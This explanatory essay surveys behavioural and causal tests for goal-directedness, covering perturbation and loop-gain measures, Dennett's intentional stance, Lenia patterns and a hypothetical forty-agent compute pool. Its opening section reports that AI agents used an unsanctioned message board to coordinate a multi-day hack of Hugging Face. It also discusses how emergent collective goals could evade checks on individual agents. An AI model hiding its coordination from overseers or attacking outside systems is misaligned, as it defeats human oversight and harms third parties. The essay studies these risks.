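# Behavioural and causal tests for goal-directedness in systems without an explicit objective

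## What the tests look for and what an outside observer can see

Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system organises its behaviour around bringing about some outcome. An explicit objective is a target, reward or instruction that someone has specified, such as the temperature an engineer sets on a thermostat or the reward used to train a game-playing program. Anyone with access to the system can read it. Other systems reach or maintain an outcome without an explicit objective. For example, it may make little sense to say that a single termite has the goal of building a mound, but *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out that an observer could use that goal to predict the colony's behaviour very well.

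Testing whether such a system pursues a goal means checking whether its behaviour depends on the outcome or whether a simpler explanation accounts for the regularity just as well. Researchers have proposed several tests. An observer can disturb the system and see whether the outcome returns, or predict its behaviour from supposed goals and beliefs, an approach that goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett. The observer can also compare the shortest descriptions of the behaviour with and without a goal, score how well a goal predicts the system's choices, or change what its actions lead to and see whether it adapts.

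The question matters in practice for networks of AI systems. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, describe the worry that several simple agents might inadvertently form a "super-agent" with goals that no member has. Checks on each member could then miss it. In early 2025, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* reported no known case of this among advanced AI agents. A year and a half later, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) described how OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reported that around 1,200 agents cooperated. Those agents were taking tests that somebody had set, so the incident is good evidence of unsanctioned coordination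 but much weaker evidence of a goal arising on its own.

### Goals, abilities, uses and regular outcomes

Having a goal is different from being able to reach it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two with a formula. It starts from the agent's policy π, the rule (possibly random) that maps what the agent has observed to what it does:

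$$\mathrm{GD}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi}]-\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}{\max_{\pi_c}\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_c}]-\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}$$

R is the score on the task and 𝔼 its average. The policy π₀ acts at random, and the maximum is over the policies π_c that the agent is able to carry out. In an invented example, an agent must stack two blocks into the tallest tower it can. Random picks average 15 cm, the best pair would give 18 cm, and the agent measures blocks so badly that even with full effort it would average 17 cm. If it averages 17 cm, its GD is (17 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 1, although it regularly misses the best tower. If it averages 16 cm, its GD is 0.5. Most of the language models that Everitt and colleagues tested scored below 1, often because they took too few measurements. But the formula needs a known score R, which an observer lacks when nobody wrote an objective.

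A goal that is wholly out of reach is even harder to detect. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, imagine a mouse looking for cheese in a grid that contains none. Its wandering looks the same as that of a mouse with no interest in cheese. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, prove that their own measure gives zero for any goal the system cannot affect. That is reasonable for a measure based on prediction, but the zero only means that behaviour gives no evidence about whether the system has the goal.

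An object can be useful without being goal-directed. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. The rock cuts the flow of water as well as a valve would, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. The thermostat is a harder case. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, an existing thermostat keeps following its old rule and cools a room that is already too cold. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat as an agent only when it is taken together with the process that created it.

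Finally, a system may end in the same state every time even though nothing in it tends towards that state. Rajcic and Søgaard replace the cheese with a black hole, and the mouse ends up inside whichever way it turns. Since every choice has the same result, an observer cannot learn anything from the result about how the mouse chooses.

### Scoring a supposed goal

To test a goal, an observer has to write it down, usually as a utility function, which gives higher scores to outcomes the system supposedly favours. A supposed goal is worth testing only if some behaviour would count against it. Jørgensen and colleagues note that every system counts as a perfect optimiser of a constant utility function, which gives all outcomes the same score, so attributing that function to a system predicts nothing about its behaviour.

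An observer can measure how well a hypothesis about a system's goal fits by its likelihood, which is the probability it gives to the behaviour the observer saw. Over many choices, the likelihood is a product of many small numbers, so it is easier to add their natural logarithms. With the sign reversed, the total measures surprise in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), and a lower total means a better fit.

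MacDermott and colleagues use the example of a mouse that moves towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. A hypothesis of pure chance gives each of two moves a probability of ½, so its log loss is −ln ½ = 0.69 nats per choice. A hypothesis that gives the move towards the cheese a probability of 0.8 has a loss of 0.22 nats when the mouse makes that move and 1.61 when it does not, an average of 0.50. The difference is 0.19 nats per choice. Over 100 choices, 80 of them towards the cheese, this adds up to about 19 nats, which means the behaviour is more than 200 million times as probable under the second hypothesis.

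This shows that chance is a bad explanation, but not that the mouse wants cheese. A mouse trained always to walk towards a yellow object would score just as well if the cheese were the only yellow thing around. Rajcic and Søgaard go further and argue that no such measure reveals an objective property of the system, only how well the system fits a formal model that someone chose. Even if they are right, we can compare fits, and a rival model that predicts better, or still predicts well where the first one fails, is the better model.

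### Watching and intervening

An outside observer can see a system's inputs, outputs and effects, but not its internal workings. What the observer can learn depends heavily on whether they can intervene on the system or only watch it.

An observer can learn a fair amount from behaviour alone. *Behavioral Inference at Scale* (2025) reports an attempt to infer the values of language-model agents from over 1.5 million sequences of their behaviour. The inference identified the agents' motivations correctly 98 to 100 per cent of the time, but its accuracy never exceeded 34 per cent for their belief systems, meaning how they interpreted their objectives. The result for motivations may not carry over to systems without a written objective, because the study worked with 36 defined profiles and an observer of such a system has no such list to choose from.

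Some uncertainty about what a system will do also remains however much data an observer collects. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows this with a small example. A medical AI system chooses treatment 0 or treatment 1 to bring about a good outcome, which also depends on the patient's blood pressure. The system might be acting on either of two models of the world. Both give the same frequency for every combination of blood pressure and outcome under each treatment, so the observer cannot tell which one the system has. Now suppose that the patients also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at the improved level. Under one model, treatment 1 then succeeds in 80 per cent of cases and treatment 0 in 20. Under the other, treatment 0 succeeds in 80 per cent and treatment 1 in 40. The system's choice depends on which model it has, so the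 observer cannot know what it will choose until someone gives the drug. This is true even though the observer knows what the system is maximising and has seen the results of both treatments.

Giving the drug is an intervention: someone sets a variable, or the rule that governs it, from outside. Setting the variable and setting the rule are quite different experiments. Kenton and colleagues put a mouse in the middle of three squares. Ice makes it slip the wrong way a quarter of the time, and the cheese lies to the right nine times in ten, so a choice to go right finds the cheese 70 per cent of the time. An experimenter who shoves the mouse to the left on one trial has changed a value. The mouse had no warning, and its way of choosing stays as it was. An experimenter who makes the ice slipperier for good, so that the mouse now slips three times in four, has changed a rule. Going right now succeeds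 only 30 per cent of the time and going left 70. Over repeated trials, a mouse that is after the cheese should learn to choose left, while a mouse with a habit of going right will keep going right. (In their causal graphs, each such rule gets a node of its own, a mechanism variable.)

An observer may have any of three kinds of access to a system. The first is watching and recording what happens. The second is altering the surroundings, which means changing what the system receives or what its actions lead to, once or as a standing rule, without touching its parts. The third is altering the system itself by removing a component, freezing a connection or replacing the policy of one part. Outsiders can watch whenever they can see the outputs, and they can sometimes alter the surroundings, but they can rarely do more to the system itself than switch off a piece of it.

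An observer who intercepts agents' messages can still miss their coordination. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025), language-model agents played a group guessing game without direct communication, so there were no messages to intercept. When Riedl gave each agent a persona and told it to think about what the others might do, the agents' behaviour became complementary in ways that served the shared task.

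### Systems that change their own parts

A mouse remains essentially the same system from one trial to the next, whereas a self-reorganising system changes its own components, their rules or the connections between them as it operates. The tests tend to make three assumptions that are harder to justify for such a system.

One is a fixed boundary between the system and its surroundings, drawn by the observer. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) discusses agents that reshape the infrastructure they act on. It cites UK AI Security Institute work on tools that agents reach through MCP, a common protocol for connecting them to outside services. Signs of AI authorship in those tools rose from 6 per cent in early 2025 to 62 per cent a year later. If an agent writes a tool and other agents come to depend on it, an observer could defend counting the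 tool as part of the system or as part of its surroundings. Reid and colleagues add that nobody has yet seen agents author or capture their infrastructure at scale.

The tests also assume fixed variables. Kenton and colleagues assume a settled procedure for measuring and setting each variable in the model. But a variable such as "where agent 12 sends its jobs" no longer refers to anything if agent 12 stops and two altered copies divide its work.

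The tests also depend on stable behaviour. In the mouse experiment, Kenton and colleagues measure a decision rule by watching many trials after learning has settled, and a system that keeps rewriting its rules may never settle. For example, an agent might send every job left for 50 trials and then every job right for 50 trials. Pooled over all 100 trials, its choices look like coin tosses, at 0.69 nats per choice, even though anyone who spots the switch can predict them almost perfectly.

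### An invented case: forty agents and 100 spare units

In a hypothetical case that later sections return to, forty software agents share a pool of machines. They pass jobs among themselves, start and stop copies, and rewrite one another's routing rules, which determine which agent gets which job. An outside observer can see the incoming jobs, the results and the amount of idle computing capacity. The observer can also send more or fewer jobs and withdraw machines, but cannot read the agents' code or messages. Nobody set a target for idle capacity, yet whenever withdrawing machines lowers it, it climbs back to about 100 units.

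At least four explanations fit what the observer has seen so far. Spare capacity is useful to whoever runs the machines, and a number as round as 100 looks deliberately chosen, but neither fact shows which explanation is right.

The agents, individually or as a group, may be pursuing a goal. If so, they free up capacity because this restores the 100 units, and they would look for another way to restore them if the usual one stopped working. For example, if stopping copies no longer freed capacity, the agents might start turning jobs away.

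A fixed reactive rule could produce the same record. For example, each agent might stop a copy whenever its jobs run late, and jobs might happen to run late when fewer than 100 units are free. This rule could stay the same while the routing rules change daily. Agents following it would keep stopping copies even if doing so no longer freed capacity.

Selection among copies is a third possibility. Copies that use more capacity may crash whenever it runs short, while those that use less survive and multiply, until the population leaves about 100 units unused. No agent needs to respond to the level of spare capacity. After a change in the rules, the population would adjust only as the mix of copies shifted.

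The number may instead come from outside the agents. A scheduler, the program that allots machines to jobs, might block any new copy that would leave fewer than 100 units free. After a cut, old jobs would finish and no new ones would start until spare capacity reached 100. The agents could then use any surplus. This figure would change if the scheduler's limit changed, but not if forty other agents replaced the current ones.

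These explanations can also be true at the same time. Selection could favour copies that actually pursue spare capacity as a goal, much as designers build a thermostat to serve a purpose of their own, and a scheduler's limit could have determined which copies survived.

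## Disturbing a system to see whether the outcome returns

If forty software agents seem to be holding 100 units of capacity free, the obvious experiment is to take some of it away and see whether it comes back. This is a perturbation test. A perturbation is a disturbance that someone applies to a system or its surroundings, and the test has five steps:

1. Name a candidate outcome and decide how to measure it.
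2. Estimate how far a disturbance would move the outcome if nothing opposed it.
3. Apply the disturbance and keep recording.
4. Compare what happened with the estimate.
5. Repeat from other starting points and with other kinds of disturbance.

The estimate is easy to get wrong. A heavy crate barely moves when someone leans on it, so an observer who forgot about friction might think something inside was pushing back. But if someone drags the crate a metre to the left, it stays there.

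### Feedback, persistence and plasticity

The idea behind the test grew out of military research. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, describes how Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. They then began studying purpose in general with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) proposed studying both machines and animals through their inputs and outputs, leaving out their internal structure. An outside observer can study them only in this way.

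In "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology", Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow called behaviour purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed at some final condition. They argued that such behaviour requires negative feedback, in which the gap between the present state and the goal steers the behaviour so as to close the gap. A torpedo that homes in on a ship works this way. A clock is designed for a purpose, but its behaviour is not purposeful in this sense because its hands are not heading for any final position.

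Their examples also show how a perturbation test can miss a goal. A snake strikes at a frog too quickly for anything it sees during the strike to correct the movement. It therefore misses if the frog moves mid-strike, although it would have changed its aim if the frog had moved a little earlier. When people with damage to the cerebellum lift a glass of water to their mouth, each correction overshoots, the hand swings more and more widely, and the water spills. They are clearly trying to drink, but an observer who looked only at whether the water reached the mouth would conclude that they were not.

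The philosopher Ernest Nagel and later the biologist Daniel McShea described goal-directed behaviour by two signs. Persistence is the tendency to return to a path after a disturbance, and plasticity is the tendency to find that path from different starting points. The homing torpedo has both, since it gets back on course after a current pushes it aside and can find the ship from many launching points. McShea's "field theory" adds that the guidance comes from outside, here from the sound of the ship. *Living systems are targeted* (2025) criticises the theory and objects to treating living things on the model of artefacts. But the theory does raise a practical problem, since whatever brings the outcome back may lie outside the system under test, as the scheduler does in the forty-agent case.

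### Flint's optimising systems

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an optimising system without dividing it into a part that steers and a part that is steered. A physical system as a whole is optimising if it tends to move from a large set of starting configurations, the basin of attraction, to a much smaller set of target configurations, and keeps doing so despite disturbances along the way.

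One example is a short program that calculates the square root of 2. It starts with a guess of 1.0 and repeatedly adjusts the guess to make (x² − 2)² smaller. If someone overwrites the guess with 3 while the program is running, the guess still ends up at 1.414. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer if someone changed a variable halfway through.

The example also shows why it matters to vary the starting point. Flint describes the basin as every number that the computer can represent, and an observer who tried only small positive numbers would find no exception. But if someone overwrites the guess with −3, the code he prints settles on −1.414, where the function is also zero. If someone overwrites it with 30, each adjustment overshoots by more than the last and the guesses diverge.

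Flint also gives examples that fail the definition. Moving one billiard ball while the others are rolling changes where they all come to rest. A satellite that someone nudges stays in its new orbit. A bottle cap keeps water inside a bottle, but a water molecule that gets out does not tend to go back in. The cap maintains a state without restoring it, and an observer who never disturbed the bottle could easily miss the difference.

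He suggests three ways to compare the systems that pass. Robustness is how many kinds of disturbance a system can absorb, and how large they can be. Duality is how clearly an observer can separate the part that acts from the part it acts on. A robot moving a vase has high duality, whereas a tree growing to full height has none. Retargetability is whether a tiny change can give the system a different target. For example, changing a few of the robot's memory cells can make it take the vase somewhere else. The forty agents would probably show little duality, because the copies that free up capacity are also the ones that use it.

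### How much of the disturbance the system cancels

Flint's robustness has no unit, but an observer can put a number on how strongly a system opposes a particular disturbance. Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, derived one for any system that settles down after a disturbance, without assuming anything about how it works inside. Suppose that the disturbance alone would move the outcome by d, and that the outcome actually moves by Δ. The loop gain G is how much the system's own reaction moves the outcome for each unit of Δ, so that

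$$\Delta = d + G\Delta \quad\text{and therefore}\quad \Delta=\frac{d}{1-G}$$

With a gain of zero, the disturbance has its full effect. A gain of 0.5 means that the system doubles the effect, and a negative gain means that the system counteracts the disturbance. In Powers's experiments, people used a control stick to move a bar of light on a screen while a computer disturbed the bar. Their gains were typically −30 or stronger, which leaves about 3 per cent of the disturbance's effect or less.

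In the forty-agent case, suppose that the observer withdraws 20 idle units. Idle capacity would fall from 100 to 80 and stay there if nothing responded, but it settles at 98, so something has cancelled 90 per cent of the cut. Then 1 − G = 20/2 = 10, and the gain is −9, which means that the response has freed nine units for each of the two still missing.

The speed of correction also matters. Powers shows that when the effects of an action take time to arrive, a system with a strong gain must make only part of the correction at each step. With a gain of −9, the full reaction to a shortfall of 20 would be to free 180 units. If the agents free a tenth of that, idle capacity goes straight to 98. If they free a fifth, or 36 units, it overshoots to 116. They then give back all 36, and idle capacity swings between 80 and 116 indefinitely. The average is still 98, but an observer who took a single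 reading might conclude that nothing had opposed the cut (at 80) or that something had overreacted (at 116), so the observer needs to keep recording.

An observer also learns little about a system's internal workings from seeing it compensate strongly. Powers gives the example of a bird whose eyes are fixed in its head and which turns its head to follow a bug. The head's movement matches the bug's almost exactly. The geometry requires any system that keeps the bug's image in the same place to turn the head by that amount, so the match does not establish a law about the bird's nervous system. Similarly, a gain of −9 frees 18 units after a cut of 20, and a gain of −30 frees 19.4, so the response mostly reflects the size of the cut.

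### Finding the source of the compensation

Powers's approach, which became known as the test for the controlled variable, therefore also requires the observer to trace the opposing influence to the system, and then to show that the influence depends on the system sensing the outcome.

For the forty agents, the scheduler is the easiest possible cause to check. It can only block new copies from starting, so if it is responsible, idle capacity will recover only as old jobs finish. The observer can fill the machines with hour-long jobs and then withdraw 20 idle units. If idle capacity returns to 98 within minutes, copies must be stopping or crashing early, which the scheduler cannot cause. If the recovery takes an hour, the scheduler becomes the more likely cause, although the agents might also be waiting for their jobs to finish.

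With the operator's help, the observer could switch off the scheduler's limit and repeat the cut. If idle capacity then falls to 80 and stays there, the limit accounted for all of the earlier recovery. A mixed result is harder to interpret. Suppose the scheduler contributes a gain of −5 and the agents a gain of −4. Without the scheduler, idle capacity would settle at 96 instead of 98, because 20/(1 + 4) = 4. The level changes by only 2 even though more than half of the gain has gone, so the observer should compare the gains before and after, not just the levels.

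To test whether the agents respond to idle capacity itself, the operator could add 20 to the figure they receive for it. In Powers's account, control systems control what they sense. If the agents produce the whole gain of −9 and act on that figure, they will bring the false reading down to 102, so the true level will fall to 82. If they react only to late jobs, the false figure will make no difference at first. Even a clear result would not show that the agents are pursuing a goal, because agents following a fixed rule could also use the figure. To distinguish a goal from a fixed rule, the observer has to change what the agents' actions lead to, as in the causal experiments discussed later.

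### Patterns that repair themselves

Researchers have run large perturbation tests on Lenia, a computer simulation in which nothing has a built-in body or goal. Lenia is a continuous cellular automaton, a grid of cells that each have a value between 0 and 1 and all update by the same rule. Each cell's value rises or falls depending on a weighted average of its neighbourhood. Under some rules, a blob of active cells holds together and moves across the grid.

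Such patterns are rare, and they often fall apart when they hit something. *Discovering Sensorimotor Agency in Cellular Automata using Diversity Search* (Hamon, Etcheverry and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that searches for more robust ones. The program picked a position on the grid, adjusted the rule and the starting pattern until the pattern reached that position, and then picked one further away. The later positions lay among randomly placed obstacles. A pattern could detect an obstacle only through damage to its own shape.

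Ten runs of the search produced 1,600 sets of rules and starting patterns. Of these, 486 gave a moving pattern, and 261 of the moving patterns survived more than 95 per cent of their obstacle tests. Choosing parameters at random, with the same number of simulations (117,000), gave 30 moving patterns, of which 20 were that robust. The random group had a higher proportion of robust patterns, at 67 per cent against 54, though 30 patterns is a small sample and the 486 include patterns from before the search reached the obstacles. The search's clearest advantage was finding far more moving patterns. The ten best patterns survived almost every test with up to 48 obstacles, but did worse when the obstacles moved fast.

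The researchers gave the search an explicit objective, a formula that scored how close a pattern came to each position the program picked. The patterns it found consist only of cells that follow a local rule, and contain no copy of that objective. They are robust because the search selected them from many candidates, a process discussed in a later section.

Cool, Hartl and colleagues (2026) used a subtler disturbance in *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent*. They placed four known Lenia patterns in ten environments with hidden regions, whose cells were left out of their neighbours' averages. They started each pattern in the middle of each environment, once facing each of 360 directions, and ran it for up to 2,000 steps, for a total of 14,400 runs.

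Cool and colleagues needed a measure of recovery that ignored a pattern's position and direction. They sorted the values of the pattern's active cells from highest to lowest and compared the sorted list with a typical one, calculated from 5,400 snapshots of the undisturbed pattern. They counted a pattern as recovered if its average difference from the typical list over five steps was no larger than the largest difference among those snapshots. The measure is crude, because it treats two patterns with the same values in different places as identical, but they found that it reliably separated intact patterns from ones that had vanished, exploded or turned into something else.

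Three of the four patterns tended to turn away from the hidden regions, although nobody had designed them to. The fourth usually died when it met one. Cool and colleagues also hid a three-by-three block of cells at every point of each pattern's body. Hiding cells on the right side made the pattern turn left, and vice versa. Large turns came only after long recoveries in which the pattern's shape was badly distorted. The points where hiding cells caused large turns were next to points where it killed the pattern.

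So the patterns regained their shape but not their direction of travel. An observer would have found a strong goal with "keeps this shape" as the candidate outcome, but no goal with "keeps heading north". Testing for "avoids hidden regions" would also have given a positive result, but Cool and colleagues explain the avoidance as a by-product of how the patterns restore their shape. They tested only four patterns and one kind of disturbance, so it is unclear how far this explanation applies to others.

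### The ball in the bowl

A ball in a bowl also returns to the same place after a push, and from any starting point inside the bowl. It has both persistence and plasticity, but hardly anyone would say it has a goal. Nagel therefore thought these two signs were not enough to show goal-directedness.

One reply is to add an energy criterion. Cool and colleagues discuss the view of Francis Heylighen, who equates goal-directedness with convergence on an attractor, a state or set of states that a system settles into. He excludes the ball by counting only systems far from equilibrium, meaning systems that depend on a continuing flow of energy. Cool and colleagues object that this also excludes Lenia, which has no obvious energy, and they would rather put the ball and Lenia's patterns on the same scale. The criterion also includes too much, since flames and hurricanes are far from equilibrium. An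 older version is too narrow. Rosenblueth and colleagues limited purpose to "active" behaviour, in which the object supplies the energy itself, but they classed a bird's soaring flight as passive, so a bird soaring back to its nest would have no purpose.

Another reply is to block the usual route. In Flint's version of the example, someone puts a barrier in the way of a ball rolling down a valley. On its own, the ball stops there, but a robot tasked with getting it to the bottom can lift it over. The two systems behave identically until the barrier goes up, so the experiment adds information. It also fits Flint's view that the difference is one of degree, because a better robot would overcome more kinds of obstacle.

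Redirecting the system is a less useful test. Someone can change the robot's target by altering a little of its code, whereas moving the ball's resting place means reshaping the valley. But a tree is also hard to redirect, because the instructions that shape it are in every cell. The operator could very easily redirect the scheduler in the forty-agent case by changing its limit from 100 to 60. An easy change of target shows that the target is stored in one accessible place, but a group of agents could pursue a goal without storing it in any one place.

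López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) argue in *A Matter of Time* that returning to a preferred state is too permissive a criterion for agency, since a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all do it. In their scheme, a system can be goal-directed by maintaining the conditions for its own survival, but it becomes an agent only when it adjusts how it interacts with its surroundings in anticipation of what might happen. Rosenblueth and colleagues had already made a similar distinction between an amoeba, which follows a moving source, and a cat, which runs towards where the mouse will be.

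An observer could look for anticipation in the forty agents by sending a burst of small jobs ten minutes before every cut. If idle capacity starts to rise after the burst and before the cut, the system may be using the burst as a warning, which a ball could never do. But a rule that frees capacity after any burst of small jobs would give the same result, so the observer would also need to send bursts without cuts and see whether the response fades.

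The ball is best treated as the lowest case on the scale of goal-directedness. Gravity and the shape of the bowl are enough to predict everything it does, including its failure to get past a barrier, and assuming it has the goal of reaching the bottom adds nothing to that prediction.

### A machine that rewires itself

A system can behave differently after a disturbance without reorganising itself. Powers applies his equations to an animal that gets one pellet of food for every n presses of a lever and keeps its supply of pellets constant. Without any change in its organisation, the animal presses twice as fast if n doubles and stops pressing if someone gives it enough free food.

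The opposite happened in the homeostat, a machine that the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built in the late 1940s. It had four units, each with a needle whose position affected the other needles through electrical connections. The connections stayed the same as long as the needles stayed within set limits. When a needle went past its limit, a switch changed that unit's connections to another setting from a random list, and it kept switching until the needles were back within limits.

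Suppose an experimenter reverses one of the homeostat's connections, so that feedback that used to steady a needle now drives it further away. Once the needle passes its limit, the switch changes the settings repeatedly until the needle eventually comes back. The thermostat with the rewired heater would keep cooling a cold room indefinitely. The homeostat therefore passes a harder version of the perturbation test than the thermostat does, although it cannot predict which settings will work.

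How long an observer waits matters much more with a system like this. For example, if one setting in twenty works and each try is independent, the machine needs 20 tries on average, and an observer who gives up after ten will miss the recovery about 60 per cent of the time. The gain measured before the disturbance is also not a reliable guide to the gain afterwards, because the connections that produced it may be gone. If the forty agents rewrite their routing rules after a large cut, the observer should measure the gain again with small cuts once the system has settled, and should not pool data from the two periods.

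If the large disturbance is repeated and the machine has to search from scratch each time, its twentieth recovery will take about as long as its first. Recoveries that get steadily faster suggest that the system has kept something from the earlier ones, perhaps a memory of what worked or, in a population of copies, a larger share of the copies that cope well. López-Díaz and Gershenson cite Ashby as an early example of equating agency with adaptive self-stabilisation. They consider this too broad, because the homeostat achieves such self-stabilisation with only random switching and a limit.

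### What the test needs and what it cannot tell apart

Most of all, the test needs a good estimate of what would have happened without any opposition. Suppose that 100 of 500 units are idle and the observer withdraws 20 at random. On average, four of the 20 will be idle. If the jobs on the other 16 simply stop, idle capacity falls by four units even if nothing responds. If it falls by only two, the system has cancelled half of the disturbance and its gain is −1. If the observer had withdrawn only idle units, the same fall of two would mean that the system had cancelled 90 per cent of the disturbance and that its gain was −9. An observer who cannot see which units are busy may not know which figure is right.

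The observer must also be able to repeat the experiment without permanently changing the system. This is a serious problem when the system reorganises, because each cut may leave a different set of agents.

Even with good estimates and many repetitions, this test does not show why an outcome returns. A return to 98 idle units after a cut of 20 could result from a goal, a fixed rule, selection among copies or a scheduler's limit. The test also cannot easily distinguish an end from a means. The agents might keep capacity free only because it lets them finish jobs on time, but their response to every cut would make keeping 100 units idle seem like the goal. To check, the observer could relax the deadlines and withdraw 20 units again. If the agents no longer restore them, finishing on time is a better candidate for the goal than spare capacity, and the observer has to repeat the test with on-time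 completion as the outcome.

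## Predicting a system by the goals and beliefs it might have

In the approach Dennett developed in works including *The Intentional Stance* (1987), an investigator supposes that a system has a certain goal, works out what it would have to believe, and predicts what it will do in an untested situation. In a perturbation test, the investigator instead starts with an outcome and looks for whatever restores it.

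### Three stances and a test

Dennett distinguishes three ways to predict what something will do. From the physical stance, an observer calculates what will happen from the state of the parts and the laws of physics. From the design stance, the observer assumes the thing will work as intended, as most people do when they predict that an alarm clock will ring at seven without knowing what is inside it. From the intentional stance, the observer treats the thing as a rational agent and predicts that it will do whatever best serves its goals, given its beliefs. According to *Dennett's Ark* in the London Review of Books, Dennett sometimes takes this stance even towards a thermostat.

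To turn the intentional stance into a test, the observer supposes a goal and works out what the system should believe from the inputs it has received. The observer then predicts the system's next action twice, once using the goal and beliefs and once without any goal, and compares the two predictions over many trials. The comparison has to cover how much calculation each prediction takes as well as how accurate it is. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) accepts that predictions from physics are more accurate than predictions from a system's design or from its goals and beliefs, but they usually take far too much calculation.

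His main example is the Game of Life, a simpler cellular automaton than Lenia. Each cell is on or off, and its next state depends only on its present state and how many of its eight neighbours are on. In principle, someone could build a chess-playing computer out of these cells. An observer could predict its next move by updating a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand steps, or by asking what a good player would do. The first method is always right, but a person can do the second in their head.

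The second method is also less precise. Dennett estimates that the intentional stance can usually rule out only about 90 per cent of the legal moves in chess. In a position with 30 legal moves, that leaves three. If the computer plays one of those three, a prediction that gave each a probability of one third has a log loss of 1.1 nats, compared with 3.4 nats for a prediction that treated all 30 moves as equally likely.

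An outside observer of the forty agents does not know the state of their parts, so the observer cannot use the physical stance. The realistic alternative to explaining the agents by goals is to treat them as devices, where a device is a rule that links inputs to outputs without reference to a goal. The next section uses Bayesian statistics to compare the two explanations.

### In what sense the pattern is real

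Dennett takes a position between treating the goals that predict a system's behaviour as real and treating them as convenient fictions. He counts a pattern as real if it can be described in some way that is shorter than a full list of the data, whether or not anyone has found that description. His example is a printed pattern of 900 dots, ten black followed by ten white and so on, with some dots the wrong colour. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. If nine dots are wrong, an observer can describe the stripes briefly and then list the exceptions at ten bits each, which takes little more than 90 bits. If half the dots are wrong, the stripes are indistinguishable from noise, and listing the exceptions takes more bits than listing every dot.

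A goal can be a real pattern in the same way, and the system's mistakes are exceptions to it. In *The Intentional Stance*, Dennett replies to the philosopher Robert Nozick about an extraterrestrial that could calculate every physical cause. *Dennett y el realismo fisicista* explains that, in Dennett's view, anyone who never takes the higher stances misses something real.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that beliefs were real only if the pattern that predicts behaviour also existed as structures in the brain. Dennett replies that order can emerge from many small details without an orderly process behind it. A system that designs itself may come to follow good rules without storing them anywhere, just as birds' wings conform to aerodynamic principles that birds do not store. If he is right, the lack of an explicit objective is not evidence that a system has no goal.

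His view also has the awkward consequence that two different patterns can be equally real. Suppose Brown and Jones predict what a woman called Ella will do by attributing different goals and beliefs to her. Out of 100 predictions, they are both right 85 times and both wrong five times. They disagree on the other ten, and each is right about five of them. Each is therefore right 90 times and treats the other's extra successes as noise. If neither can find a pattern in those successes, Dennett thinks there may be no deeper fact about which of them has found Ella's real beliefs.

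### Reading a machine's internal states as beliefs

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, check for consistency instead of comparing predictions. A POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) is a decision problem in which the agent cannot see the true state of the world and has to infer it from signals.

Their check needs a complete description of the machine: its internal states m, its inputs i, the rule that takes it from one state to the next, and the output ω(m) that it gives in each state. The observer then proposes a decision problem and an interpretation map ψ, which translates every internal state into a set of probabilities for the hidden states h. Two conditions must hold whenever the machine moves from m to m′ after an input that the decision problem allows:

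$$\psi(h'|m')=\frac{\sum_h \kappa(h',i|h,\omega(m))\,\psi(h|m)}{\sum_{h,h''}\kappa(h'',i|h,\omega(m))\,\psi(h|m)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \omega(m)=\pi^*(\psi(m))$$

Here κ is the probability that the decision problem assigns to the next hidden state and input, and π* is the problem's optimal policy. The first condition requires the supposed beliefs to update by Bayes' rule. The second requires the machine to choose the best action given those beliefs.

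Biehl and Virgo demonstrate this with a problem that Edward Sondik solved in 1978. The machine's internal state is a single number, which they interpret as the probability that the world is in hidden state 1 rather than 2. Suppose the number is 0.5, and the machine takes action 2 and then receives signal 1. In Sondik's problem, the probability of hidden state 1 is 0.45 after the action but before the signal arrives. Signal 1 appears 90 per cent of the time in state 1 and 40 per cent of the time in state 2, so Bayes' rule gives (0.45 × 0.9)/(0.45 × 0.9 + 0.55 × 0.4) = 0.648. The machine's own rule changes its number to the same value. The machine switches to action 1 only when the number is below 0.1188, as Sondik's solution requires.

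The beliefs must be consistent but need not be correct, so a machine can pass the check while solving a problem unrelated to its real surroundings. However, a machine that only approximates Bayes' rule fails. Most importantly, the check requires knowing the machine's internal states, so an outside observer of the forty agents could not run it. Even the operator would have to describe every rewrite of a routing rule as a change of state within one fixed machine.

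### Attributing goals without internal states

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, do without internal states. They start from the system's policy, which they model as a "transducer": a complete account of how it would respond to every sequence of inputs, including sequences that nobody has tried. The observer then proposes a "teleo-environment", which takes in the system's actions and returns inputs, along with a success signal that the system cannot see. It represents a goal and a set of beliefs together. An observer may attribute the teleo-environment ε to a system with policy π if no other policy π′ gives a better chance of succeeding at least once:

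$$\Pr(\text{success at least once}\mid\pi,\varepsilon)\;\ge\;\Pr(\text{success at least once}\mid\pi',\varepsilon)\quad\text{for every }\pi'$$

Suppose the first step of such a system succeeds nine times in ten and leads to place X. Otherwise it fails and leads to place Y. The system cannot tell the two places apart. In X, action A would bring a second success, and in Y, action B would bring a first one. X is much more likely, but B is the best choice because a second success adds nothing. McGregor and colleagues show that the system's attributed beliefs can always follow Bayes' rule over time, provided they include the assumption that it has not yet succeeded.

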